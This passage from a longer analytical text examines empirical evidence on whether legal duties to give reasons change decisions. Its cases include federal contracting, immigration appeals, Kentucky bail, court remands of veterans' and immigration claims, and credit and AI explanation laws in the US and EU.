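The duty also seems to have reduced the number of large contracts. The draft's estimate implies a drop of about 54 percent relative to small contracts. Stiglitz could not tell whether the missing contracts were favours that nobody could have defended in public or useful purchases that officials gave up because of the paperwork.

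This fall and the main result together suggest that the duty may not have increased the number of competitions. Suppose that without the duty, agencies would have signed 100 large contracts, 60 of them with competition. A rise of 35 points brings the share with competition to 95 percent, but a 54 percent fall in volume leaves only 46 contracts, about 44 of them with competition. Even with the smallest fall in volume within the margin of error, about 35 percent, only 62 contracts would have competition. On these figures, the duty worked mainly by deterring uncompeted awards, few of which turned into competitions. The agencies may have bought the same things through smaller contracts, or from firms outside the programme, or not at all.

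The mix of winning firms also changed. Tribal firms' share of large awards fell by about 35 percentage points relative to their share of small ones. Some fall was likely, because officials had been able to give these firms any contract without competition. The share going to firms with addresses in or near Washington, DC, rose by 21 points after adjusting for year and agency, but by only 1 point without those adjustments. Stiglitz suggests that firms near the capital may have better access to lawyers who know how to handle such requirements. Another possibility is that tribal firms had held a disproportionate number of contracts that officials could not justify.

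It is also hard to tell which part of the reform the officials responded to. They had to publish the justification, and a more senior official had to approve it. An official might have invited bids to avoid writing a justification of several pages, because a losing firm or a journalist could read it, or because the senior official would probably reject it. In the earlier model, these are the cost of a defensible reason (*c*), the loss from getting caught (*L*) and the chance of failing review (*p*), and the reform raised all three together. In Stiglitz's laboratory games, review appeared to matter most, but the participants were volunteers and the sums were small.

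Officials also had to give written reasons only if they chose not to invite bids. Such a "comply or explain" duty makes one option more work than the other, and could move officials towards the easier option even if writing reasons did not improve their judgment. A judge who must write an opinion whichever side wins does not face that difference in effort.

### Deportation appeals without opinions

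In immigration appeals, the government made the opposite change by letting officials stop explaining some decisions. The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department, reviews immigration judges' rulings, including deportation orders. In October 1999, a new rule allowed a single board member to affirm a ruling without an opinion in some cases. According to a summary by AILA, an association of immigration lawyers, the result had to be correct, any errors had to be harmless, and the appeal had to be governed by settled precedent or raise only insubstantial issues.

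By February 2002 the board had almost 58,000 pending appeals, more than 13,000 of them over three years old. Attorney General John Ashcroft proposed having single members decide many more appeals alone, and the Department of Justice (2002) announced that August that this would become the "dominant method" of deciding appeals. The board began issuing more summary rulings, with no elaboration, before the rule took effect on September 25. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed*, these made up 9 percent of its decisions in February, 38 percent in March, and more than half by August. Virtually all of them upheld the immigration judge.

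People who appealed also began to lose more often. The board rejected 59 percent of appeals in October 2001 and 86 percent in October 2002. According to AILA, the share of decisions favouring the person who appealed fell from one in four to one in ten. The figures differ, and the sources may classify partial successes and returned cases differently, but both show a steep decline in successful appeals.

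The newspaper's figures allow a rough check on whether the board had just stopped writing opinions for appeals it would have rejected anyway. The table is based on the assumptions that summary rulings made up 9 percent of decisions in October 2001 and 50 percent a year later, and that all of them were rejections.

| Out of every 100 decisions | October 2001 | October 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected without an explanation | 9 | 50 |
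| Rejected with an explanation | 50 | 36 |
| Not rejected | 41 | 14 |

Unexplained rejections rose by 41 and explained ones fell by 14, so total rejections rose by 27. Appeals that the board did not reject fell by the same number. If the appeals were similar in both years, the board changed its decisions as well as how much it wrote.

The appeals decided before and after the change may not have been similar. A board trying to clear a backlog has good reason to start with hopeless appeals, which would raise the rejection rate for a while even if every appeal got the same answer it would have got before. Several other things changed at about the same time. One member now decided most appeals alone, without having to persuade colleagues. The new rule required members to defer to the immigration judge on the facts, which the board had previously been free to reconsider, although members could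 still review questions of law and discretion afresh. Ashcroft also cut the board from 23 members to 11, and a former member complained that he had removed the liberals.

AILA dates the fall in successful appeals to the spring of 2002, when summary rulings first spread and before the rule on deference took effect, so deference probably can't explain the whole fall. But the members had known since February that about half of them would lose their seats, and those who wanted to stay had a motive to decide quickly and, perhaps, in the way they thought Ashcroft preferred.

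By January 2006 the backlog had halved, to about 28,000. The Department of Justice defended the reform by pointing to the federal courts, which hear appeals from the board. According to feedback from several courts and the department's own lawyers, the courts were affirming and overturning the board's decisions at much the same rates as before. If the board had started making many more mistakes, the courts would probably have overturned it more often.

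However, AILA found that the rate of appeals to the federal courts tripled between October 2001 and October 2002. The increase in losing appellants explains only part of this, because rejections rose by less than half. With three times as many challenges, a steady rate of reversal means that the courts overturned a larger share of all board decisions. For example, if 5 of every 100 board decisions had gone to court before the reform and 15 did so afterwards, and the courts overturned a tenth each time, the share overturned would have risen from one in 200 to three in 200. People who would previously have accepted a loss were now going to court and winning about as often as earlier challengers had. Some may have gone because they had received no explanation, and others because an appeal delayed deportation.

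As under the Federal Circuit's Rule 36, board members could skip the opinion only when they affirmed, and this may have tempted undecided members to affirm. That could explain the higher rejection rate, but so could the smaller board, the new deference to immigration judges and the rush to clear old cases.

### A few words on the phone in Kentucky

Kentucky courts have scored defendants' risk before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. In 2011, an official would interview a newly arrested person and add up points for things like missed court dates and pending cases. The official then phoned a judge and reported whether the total meant low, moderate or high risk. The judge decided within minutes whether to require money for release.

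Under the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), which took effect on June 8, 2011, a court "shall" release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money up front. For moderate-risk defendants, the court should also consider conditions such as electronic monitoring. The law set no release default for high-risk defendants.

Judges could depart from the default with very little effort. According to Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, they had to give a reason, but in practice this meant saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the official on the phone. The statute required written reasons in a narrower situation. Most defendants who stayed in jail earned a credit of $100 a day towards their bail, and a judge who refused to release someone under that scheme had to explain why in a written order. A separate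 section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes required written reasons for refusing to release people charged with drug offences that could lead to presumptive probation.

Even so, judges changed their decisions. Albright studied about 131,000 initial bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013, using high-risk defendants as the comparison group because the law set no new default for them. Before the law, judges set no money bail in 32 percent of all cases. The new default raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who received no money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points, an increase of about half.

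Albright also compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk, which fell between 13 and 14 points. Judges heard only the category, so they might treat someone with 14 points more harshly because of the word "high". Albright therefore measured the gap between the two groups before the law and subtracted it from the gap afterwards. The default again made lenient bail about 50 percent more common. However, the way of calculating risk had changed in March 2011, so there were less than three months of data from before the law to check that the groups had been moving in parallel.

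Albright attributes the change mainly to political cover. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime can expect public anger, but can now say that the legislature recommended release. The judges already knew each defendant's risk level before June 2011, so the default gave them no new information. Having to say "flight risk" may have discouraged a few of them from asking for money, but this requirement and the default began together and applied to the same cases, so the data can't be used to separate their effects. Political cover seems the more likely explanation, because saying two words takes a judge very little time.

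Most judges still departed from the default often. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the median Kentucky judge released only 37 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and so overrode the default about two-thirds of the time. The share of these defendants who got out of jail before trial rose from 63 to 67 percent. If judges had always followed the recommendation, it would have risen to 100 percent. The small increase is compatible with the larger one that Albright found, because many people whom judges excused from paying bail would otherwise have found the money and got out.

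A 2018 study of the same reform by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found a significant change in how judges set bail, but the change faded as they returned to their old habits. The requirement to state a reason would not have stopped them, because a judge could say "flight risk" in case after case without the reason being published or needing a superior's approval.

Judges in places with more Black defendants followed the default less often, so Black defendants gained less from it than white defendants with the same scores. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may have thought the recommendation gave them less political protection. Requiring judges to give a reason such as "flight risk" would not reveal this pattern, because that reason sounds equally legitimate in every county.

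Comparing the drug cases with others might isolate the effect of requiring written reasons. A judge who refused release had to give the reasons in a written order if the charge could lead to presumptive probation, while for many other defendants of similar risk a spoken phrase was enough. If refusals fell further in the drug cases, the writing requirement might be the cause, although the same law also treated these defendants more leniently in other ways.

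### Answering for pay at one company

Emilio Castilla, who studies organisations, published a 2015 study of a large private company that had changed how it awarded performance-based pay to almost 9,000 employees. Before the change, women, ethnic minorities and employees born outside the United States received smaller rewards than US-born white men who had the same performance ratings and similar qualifications, and who worked in the same jobs and units for the same managers.

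The ratings make this a better test than a comparison of average pay. If a manager gives two people in the same job the same score, then gives one a 3 percent raise and the other 2.6 percent, the manager can't attribute the difference to performance without contradicting the scores. If both employees started at $50,000 and received those raises every year, after ten years the second would earn about $2,600 a year less than the first.

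Senior management then introduced what Castilla calls accountability and transparency. Managers became answerable for the rewards they gave, and people higher up received information about how those rewards were distributed. The pay gaps between employees with the same ratings narrowed afterwards.

The company did much more than ask managers for reasons. If senior staff can see that one unit gives women smaller rises for the same scores, they can correct the figures, or managers may adjust them first to avoid an awkward conversation. Either would narrow the gap even if managers gave no reasons. To find out who narrowed it, a researcher could compare the rises managers first proposed with those the company finally paid. If the first proposals had become more equal, managers were probably anticipating scrutiny or thinking more carefully, but if only the final figures had, somebody else was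 correcting them.

Because a table of pay rises by group compares many decisions at once, it can also expose a bias that no single explanation would reveal, as in the résumé experiments. This kind of monitoring works best when many people have comparable jobs and ratings, as they did at this company, and would be much less useful to an employer with six staff.

Castilla studied a single firm and had no similar firm without the reform to compare it with. Other changes in the same years, such as new managers or wider publicity about unequal pay, could have contributed. A company that chooses to investigate its own pay gaps may also be unusually willing to close them.

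### What the four comparisons isolate

The reforms differ in what researchers can hold constant and in how much changed along with the duty to give reasons.

| | Change to reasons | Comparison | What else changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal contracts | Written justification for uncompeted awards above $20 million | Smaller contracts in the same programme | Publication and senior approval | Competition up by 31 to 35 points, but fewer large awards |
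| Immigration appeals | No opinion needed to affirm | The same board a year earlier | Single members, deference on facts, a smaller board, a push to clear old cases | Rejections up from 59% to 86% |
| Kentucky bail | A few spoken words to depart from the default | High-risk defendants | The default itself | No-money bail up by 10 to 15 points, then some erosion |
| Company pay | Managers answerable for rewards | The same firm before the reform | Monitoring and shared pay data | Gaps narrowed |

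The procurement study gives the best evidence that a reform changed decisions, because its small and large contracts came from the same programme in the same years. An economic slump or a new administration would have affected both. Researchers can't directly compare immigration appeals decided with and without opinions, because the board omitted opinions in appeals it considered easy instead of choosing appeals at random.

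The Kentucky and procurement reforms both made one option the default and required a reason for choosing the other. Contracting officials had to write a justification, publish it and get it approved, and awards without competition became much rarer. Kentucky judges only had to say a phrase on the phone, and most continued to depart from the default freely. The model of the official's choice predicts this result when giving a reason takes almost no effort and nobody checks it. But judges also faced a more serious risk in following the default, because they may release someone who goes on to hurt a stranger, while a contracting official who invites bids risks some delay. Judges might therefore have resisted a heavier duty as well.

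A cleaner test would require senior approval for every large contract awarded without competition, but a written justification for only a randomly chosen half. Such experiments are rarely possible, so researchers mostly have to wait for governments to change the rules, as has happened in the 8(a) programme. The Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, reports that most agencies must now justify and get extra approval for awards above $25 million made without competition, while the threshold at the Department of Defense, the programme's largest user, is $100 million. For contracts between those amounts, a researcher could check whether defence officials stopped inviting bids once they no longer had to give reasons for not doing so. But the approval requirement was dropped at the same time, so the comparison would not separate its effect from that of written reasons.

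## What happens after a court sends a decision back for better reasons

When a court sends a decision back for better reasons, the second decision is a test of whether having to explain a decision changes it. Suppose a court finds that the Social Security Administration refused the rug inspector's claim without discussing evidence that the old job involved constant bending. If the agency refuses again on the same file with a fuller explanation, the duty to give reasons has probably changed only the text, but if it approves the claim, having to explain itself better may have changed the decision.

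This test has several weaknesses. By the time the agency decides again, the inspector's back may be worse or a lawyer may have found a new medical report, and either could lead to an approval unrelated to the explanation. Remanded cases also leave out people who never sued and bad refusals that an examiner dropped while drafting the letter.

An agency may also repeat its decision because the decision was right. In the invented benefits agency described earlier, 120 of 600 refusals were wrong. If a court sent back 100 of its typical refusals because the explanations were inadequate, about 20 would be wrong. A duty to give reasons that worked perfectly would change those 20 and leave the other 80, but a researcher who saw 80 refusals repeated might conclude that sending the cases back had been pointless.

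### Veterans' claims in the United States

American veterans who are refused disability benefits can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which is part of the Department of Veterans Affairs. In 1988 Congress created a court to review the Board's decisions and required the Board to give "reasons or bases" for each one. The court enforces this requirement strictly. Ridgway and Ames (2018), in *Misunderstanding Chenery and the Problem of Reasons-or-Bases Review*, report that the court remands almost 80 percent of cases, and that about four-fifths of its remands are for inadequate reasons. Often the Board has discussed the relevant evidence, but not thoroughly enough to satisfy the court.

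The 80 percent figure excludes abandoned and dismissed claims, and apparently includes remands that both sides agreed to. In the 2016 fiscal year, the court's eight active judges sent back 41 percent of the issues before them. An issue is a claim for one benefit, and an appeal may contain several. One judge sent back 60 percent and another 26 percent. Unless their cases were very different, the Board could not easily have learned what counts as a good enough explanation.

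Ridgway followed 225 issues that the court remanded in the first nine weeks of 2011. The Board granted 35 of them as soon as they came back and refused about 9 percent. It sent most of the rest to regional offices to collect more evidence, and later granted 57 of those.

| | Granted on the evidence already in the file | Granted on new evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as the issue came back | 28 | 7 | 35 |
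| After at least one more remand | 4 | 53 | 57 |
| All grants | 32 | 60 | 92 |

About 41 percent of the 225 issues therefore ended in a grant, but only 14 percent ended in a grant based on the evidence the Board had when it first refused. New evidence was common partly because the department must collect any treatment records created since the last decision. Many veterans also hire their first lawyer only after the Board has refused them. By then the lawyer can do little to change the file, and so looks for any fault in the Board's explanation that will get the file reopened. Ridgway and Ames conclude that the main benefit of a remand was the extra time to add evidence.

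The 14 percent is the better measure of how often the Board changed its mind because it had to explain itself again. It could still be too high, because a board that decided the same file twice would sometimes give different answers even if nobody had criticised its reasons. To find out how often, the court would have to send back some refusals without comment. The figure could also be too low as a measure of the Board's original mistakes, because some of the 60 veterans who won on new evidence may have deserved to win on the old evidence too.

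Ridgway and Ames also looked at the Board's work as a whole. Before the court existed, the Board sent 13 to 21 percent of appeals back for more evidence each year, and by 1992 it was sending back half. Refusals fell sharply, but grants hardly changed. Between 2005 and 2016 the Board granted 12 to 15 percent of issues every year, even as its refusals fell from 45 percent in 2009 to 24 percent in 2016.

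That steady grant rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts an issue again each time the Board decides it. Suppose the Board grants 13 percent of the issues it sees, and 80 percent of those it sends to regional offices eventually return. The Board would eventually have granted about 18 percent of issues in 2009, when it sent back 37 percent, and about 23 percent in 2016, when it sent back 54 percent. This rough calculation assumes that the Board grants returning issues as often as new ones, and Ridgway and Ames found that the two grant rates were similar. The Board's database also doesn't track issues that never return, some of which the regional offices granted. More veterans may therefore have won in the end, though probably because of new evidence rather than better reasoning.

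The growth in delays is much clearer. The average appeal took 462 days in 1991 and 1,698 days in 2016, not counting time spent at regional offices after a remand. In the decade before the court's rulings took effect, the average had stayed between 398 and 499 days. Ridgway and Ames blame the court, and the timing supports them, but they had no similar benefits system without a court to use as a comparison. Appeals also grew more complicated, from an average of 1.3 issues in the early 1960s to 2.8 in 2016.

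Ridgway, a past president of the court's bar association and the founder of a veterans' law website, has inside knowledge of the field but also a stake in the debate over how the court should work. The figures come from the Board's database, so the Board's own staff classified the faults that the court found in the Board's work.

### Immigration cases that came back

For *Remand and Dialogue in Administrative Law* (2019), law professor Christopher Walker and lawyer James Saywell obtained immigration decisions through a freedom of information request and tried to match them with the court rulings that had prompted them. The government had blacked out so much that research assistants had to compare dates and facts to find the matches. Walker and Saywell matched 258 rulings. In 45 of them, the court had decided a question it would normally have left to the agency. The other 213 were ordinary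 remands.

Everyone in the sample had lost before the agency the first time. After an ordinary remand, 108 of the 213 (51 percent) won at least some of what they had asked for, such as asylum, and 44 (21 percent) lost outright. Nine of the 44 had failed to appear. The government closed or ended another 34 cases, often without recording why. In some of these, the person had qualified to stay in another way, and at least four people had died. Most of the remaining cases were still undecided.

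So at least half of the outcomes changed, far more than the 14 percent of veterans' issues that the Board granted on the same file. But Walker and Saywell did not separate new evidence from old, and their remands were for errors of every kind, not just poor explanations. Their sample was also unusual because about 92 percent of the people in it had a lawyer, while an earlier study found that only about two in five people facing deportation did.

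The Board of Immigration Appeals discussed the court's reasons in 79 percent of the cases, and at length in 23 percent. It sometimes admitted a mistake, as when it corrected the date of a man's earlier conviction. In *Lemus-Losa*, it considered the court's objections carefully and then wrote that "we respectfully reaffirm our prior determination". The Board could therefore discuss a ruling thoroughly and still reach either result, so the 79 percent figure shows only that it read the rulings.

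The average remand took 2.2 years, and half took more than 1.6. The wait was about the same for people who won and people who lost. In *Negusie*, a case outside the sample that the Supreme Court remanded in 2009, the agency took more than eleven years.

Walker had also interviewed senior officials responsible for appeals at a dozen US agencies, in a study with Matthew Wiener for the Administrative Conference of the United States. Many said they paid close attention to remands and discussed them at meetings, and that their agencies used them in training and guidance for the officials who hear cases first. If so, a remand could affect people who never go to court. But these officials were describing their own agencies, and the study did not check whether decisions changed after the training.

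### Other agencies and other countries

American lawyers usually assume that when a court finds fault with an agency's decision, its ruling controls what the agency does next. Schuck and Elliott (1990) tested this assumption in *To the Chevron Station* and found that agencies made major changes after about 40 percent of remands in the 1980s. A writer on the blog Notice & Comment, who had just described a dispute that went to an appeals court at least twice and ended with nothing changed, thought this surprisingly high.

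Robin Creyke and John McMillan (2004) asked Australian government agencies what had happened after courts overturned their decisions. About 60 percent of the people who had won in court eventually got a favourable result. In England and Wales, Varda Bondy, Lucinda Platt and Maurice Sunkin (2015) surveyed lawyers about claims that had reached a full hearing. Most claimants who won obtained a tangible benefit, and public bodies that had to decide again usually did not just repeat the original decision. But lawyers may be more willing to answer a survey about a win that brought the client a benefit.

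The US Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2007 that about two-thirds of the Social Security disability claims that courts sent back ended in an award of benefits.

| Decisions sent back | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US veterans' claims | Benefit granted on the evidence already in the file | 14% |
| US veterans' claims | Benefit granted on any evidence | 41% |
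| US agencies in the 1980s | Major change in the agency's position | About 40% |
| US immigration cases | At least some of the relief sought | 51% |
| Australian government decisions | Favourable result for the person who sued | About 60% |
| US disability claims | Benefit awarded | About two-thirds |
| England and Wales | Tangible benefit for the claimant | Most |

### Why the shares differ

Much of the variation comes from what researchers counted. The two veterans' figures cover the same 225 issues, but the larger is almost three times the smaller because it includes new evidence. None of the other studies separated out new evidence. If they had, their figures would probably have been lower too, though not necessarily by as much.

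The outcome also depends on the type of error. If a court rules that an agency misread the law, the agency may have lost its only ground for refusing, but if the error was failing to discuss a doctor's report, the agency can discuss it and refuse again. The veterans' court mostly issues rulings of the second type, which helps explain why so few of its remands led to a grant on the same file. The other studies cover a wider mix of errors.

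At a new hearing after a remand, disability claimants get more than a new explanation, because they can usually add medical evidence and testify again. They are also older by then, and Social Security's rules are more generous to older people, so some may qualify on the same medical evidence that the agency found insufficient two years earlier. An award for that reason would count as a success in the table even if the first refusal was correct at the time.

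The people deciding may also have changed. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not given an adequate reason for declining to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. In 2008, under President Bush, the agency published more reasons for not regulating them. In 2009, under President Obama, it found that the gases endangered public health and welfare, which led to regulation. A study of the case would therefore have recorded no change if it ended in 2008, but a reversal if it ended a year later. In *Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand*, Glicksman and Hammond (2017) suspect that agencies are usually almost as free after a remand as before, and that their speed depends partly on whether the current president wants the same result.

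One remand changed very little. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the EPA should have considered costs before deciding to regulate toxic emissions from power plants. The rule stayed in force while the agency reconsidered, partly because most of the electricity companies that had challenged it asked for that, having already paid for the equipment to comply. In early 2016 the EPA reissued the rule using information it already had, including extensive data on costs and benefits. The repeated result doesn't show whether the agency was justifying a decision it never intended to change or the rule had been worth its cost all along.

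### Whether courts should excuse harmless mistakes

If most remands for poor explanations lead to the same answer, courts could save time by adopting Bagley's proposal to excuse harmless mistakes. *Remedial Restraint in Administrative Law* compares remands with the rule that bars illegally obtained evidence from criminal trials. Courts make exceptions to that rule when the harm from excluding the evidence outweighs the benefit of deterring police misconduct, and Bagley thinks they should weigh the harms and benefits of remands in a similar way. Excusing more mistakes might make agencies a little more careless, but nobody knows how much, and the present practice also relies on a guess about how agencies will respond.

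Walker replied in *Against Remedial Restraint in Administrative Law* (2017) that a court looking for harmless mistakes will sometimes excuse a harmful one, which worries Walker more than sending cases back unnecessarily. Much of the dispute concerns agencies that skip the required period for public comment. Bagley's main example is an Obama administration programme for unauthorised immigrants, which courts blocked partly because the government had not asked for comments. Bagley notes that the public had already debated the programme intensely. Walker replies that judges would then have to consider whether television interviews, or even Twitter, adequately replaced the legal procedure. Walker concedes that Bagley is "on firmer ground" about poor explanations.

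Walker also argues that remands discipline the whole agency. Federal courts review fewer than 2 percent of immigration decisions, so a judge who corrects one case helps one person directly. A remand obliges the agency to find its own mistake, which may lead it to treat similar people better. An agency that expects to have to redo poor work also has a reason to do it properly the first time.

Some evidence suggests that agencies respond. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, found that agencies tend to improve their analysis after losing in court. Its most striking example is the SEC, whose economic analysis improved measurably after several prominent defeats. The veterans' Board can also react quickly. In 2016 the court ruled that medical examinations of damaged joints had to include certain tests of movement. Soon afterwards, the share of claims about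 damaged joints that the Board sent back for more evidence rose from 54 to 62 percent in one month.

But neither response shows that the agencies made better decisions. The SEC may just have written a better analysis of rules it had already decided to adopt. The Board's extra remands mostly replaced refusals, but its grants also fell slightly, so some veterans who would have been paid at once had to wait. Remands clearly influence how agencies work and what they write, but the evidence that they improve results for people who never sue is much weaker and comes largely from officials' own accounts.

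Ridgway and Ames argue that the veterans' court should stop asking for better explanations of ordinary facts and instead decide whether the Board's findings were clearly wrong. In their view, *Chenery* requires judges to leave policy to agencies, but not questions such as whether a particular veteran's injury began in service. Their proposal would spare many people a long wait. Only 32 of the 225 remands led to a grant on the same file, so roughly six in seven did not correct a clearly wrong finding.

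The court would have difficulty recognising the 32 veterans whose evidence already supported benefits. It has not received the complete record of each case since 2008, few of its judges have handled claims inside the department, and it overturns a decision outright in only about 1 percent of issues. A court that cautious might uphold many of the refusals it now sends back. Some of the 32 would then lose their benefits, and the 60 veterans who won on new evidence would have had to find another way to reopen their claims. Excusing harmless mistakes is safer where judges can read the whole file and see that only one answer is possible, as the Canadian rule requires.

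## Laws that require explanations of automated decisions

A court can order better reasons only if somebody challenges the decision, and a person refused by software may not know what to challenge. Several laws therefore require explanations of consequential decisions, meaning those with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as decisions about credit, work or housing. The laws differ in who must give the explanation and how specific it must be. None requires anyone to check that an explanation is true before giving it.

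### Credit refusals in the United States

US lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, entitles anyone refused credit to the specific reasons. A lender generally must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It can send the reasons with the refusal or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the adverse action notice to give the principal reasons. A lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

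The regulation includes a sample notice with tick boxes for about two dozen reasons, such as "length of employment" and "bankruptcy", and a space for anything else. If the lender used a credit bureau's report, the notice names the bureau, with a statement that the bureau played no part in the decision and cannot explain it. The lender's explanation can be as short as "length of employment", because the official commentary on the regulation does not require lenders to describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant.

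The commentary does require the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender considered or scored. That rules out pretext, but it leaves lenders some choice about which true factors to name. A lender that scores applications may name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or for all applicants. The following invented example uses a pass mark of 105.

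| | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of employment | 15 | 30 | 31 |
| Debts compared with income | 25 | 33 | 52 |
| Payment record | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| Total | 80 | 106 | 132 |

The main reason is length of employment under the first method, with a gap of 15 points, and debt under the second, with a gap of 27. Suppose an applicant can score at most 35 points for employment. Even after 40 years in the same job, this applicant would have had 100 points and been refused. Length of employment is then an accurate reason under the regulation, but more years in the job would not have been enough to change the decision. An applicant who stays in a job for years because of the notice may be refused again.

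The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons for its results. In 2023 it added that lenders may not tick the closest box on the sample form if the real reason isn't listed. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of what they had bought would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history".

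The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The statute, the regulation and the commentary on accuracy stayed in force, so a lender that cannot explain its model's refusals is still breaking the law. But lenders may reasonably conclude that the bureau is less interested in pursuing them.

Applicants can sue for their losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. They have little evidence to base a suit on, though, because the lender holds both the model and the files of the people it approved. Bank examiners can see both, but they look only at samples.

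### European rights to an explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. Companies may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Article 15 lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the company normally has a month to reply.

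A loan applicant in Germany used these rights to request information from SCHUFA, a credit agency that had given the applicant's score to a bank. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its methods, but kept the weight of each factor secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the bank would have owed an explanation, and it lacked the information to give one. The American sample notice instead refers the applicant back to the lender.

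The court went further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The judges suggested that a company could tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different, which comes close to requiring the reasons that actually produced the decision.

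The ruling also requires a company that claims a trade secret to show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The regulator or court can compare the explanation with the process behind it, but only if the person pursues the dispute that far.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR does not, because it can apply even when a human made the final choice. It applies to decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. A person who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article sets no deadline for the answer.

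This right was due to start on August 2, 2026. Amendments adopted that year postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems until December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the act, so its start date is open to some argument. It will probably have little effect before the main rules apply, because it depends on the definition of a high-risk system.

### Colorado's replacement law

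Colorado passed a broad act on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. It covers technology whose output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

An organisation that uses such a tool and decides against someone has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. It must also tell the person how to find out what types of data the tool used and where they came from. The person can correct false data, but not a score or prediction, and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision where that is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to overrule the tool and must not simply default to its output.

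As filed in August, the Colorado attorney general's draft rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), would require organisations to state the principal reasons for a decision specifically and accurately. Colorado's statute does not expressly require reasons, and the law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, described the draft rules as going well beyond it. An organisation that could not accurately explain why its tool influenced the decision would be breaking the law. Colorado would thus adopt for employers and landlords much the same position that the federal bureau had withdrawn for lenders. A lender that sends a federal adverse action notice would not have to give its reasons again.

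The draft's examples show how little detail might satisfy it. A landlord who set a high deposit could write that the application "did not provide sufficient rental history". It would also be specific enough to tell someone that the decision was based on "health condition information", although they would not learn which condition counted or why. The August draft required more detail about scores. If a risk score was a principal reason, the notice would have to disclose the score, such as 82 out of 100, and identify the data behind it.

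The attorney general's office issued a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. The most useful objection in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, was to the test for whether a tool influenced a decision. Suppose Ana Ortiz, the dismissed dispatcher, applies for a job in Denver. Software scores her application 40 out of 100, and a hiring manager reads the score and rejects her. Under the draft, the law would presume that the score influenced the manager because it concerned Ortiz, the manager reviewed it, and it was consistent with the rejection.

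Crenshaw replies that this mistakes correlation for causation, since a manager may reach the same conclusion independently. The objection is fair, because if the software would reject 80 of 100 applicants and the manager would reject 80 without looking at it, they must agree on at least 60 rejections. But Ortiz can't find out what the manager would have done without the score, and the employer is better placed to show it. The draft lets the employer rebut the presumption with evidence recorded at the time, such as an independent review of substantial information. Employment law similarly makes an employer produce a reason once a worker has shown suspicious facts.

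The Chamber also objected to naming every source of personal data and asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. Technology and banking groups were among those that complained about the timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The privacy group EPIC called the rules a positive step but told the hearing that many of them would let organisations "continue to avoid responsibility".

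The rules are due by January 1, but a lawsuit makes it uncertain when enforcement will start. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026, a month before the legislature replaced it. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the case could delay the new law too. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the suit was continuing and that enforcement was suspended. It is unclear how far a suspension of enforcement under the old act protects companies from the new one. In late November, privacy lawyers were still preparing for January 1.

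### California's narrower trigger

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. California's apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million, and only when technology substantially replaces human judgment. A business falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

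Ortiz's hiring manager might meet that test, and then a Californian employer would owe Ortiz no explanation under these rules. The test gives employers a reason to involve a capable human, which may improve some decisions, but also a reason to claim that a manager who approves the software's rankings in bulk has analysed each one. Colorado's broader definition avoids this problem, but it requires employers to send notices even about tools that made little difference.

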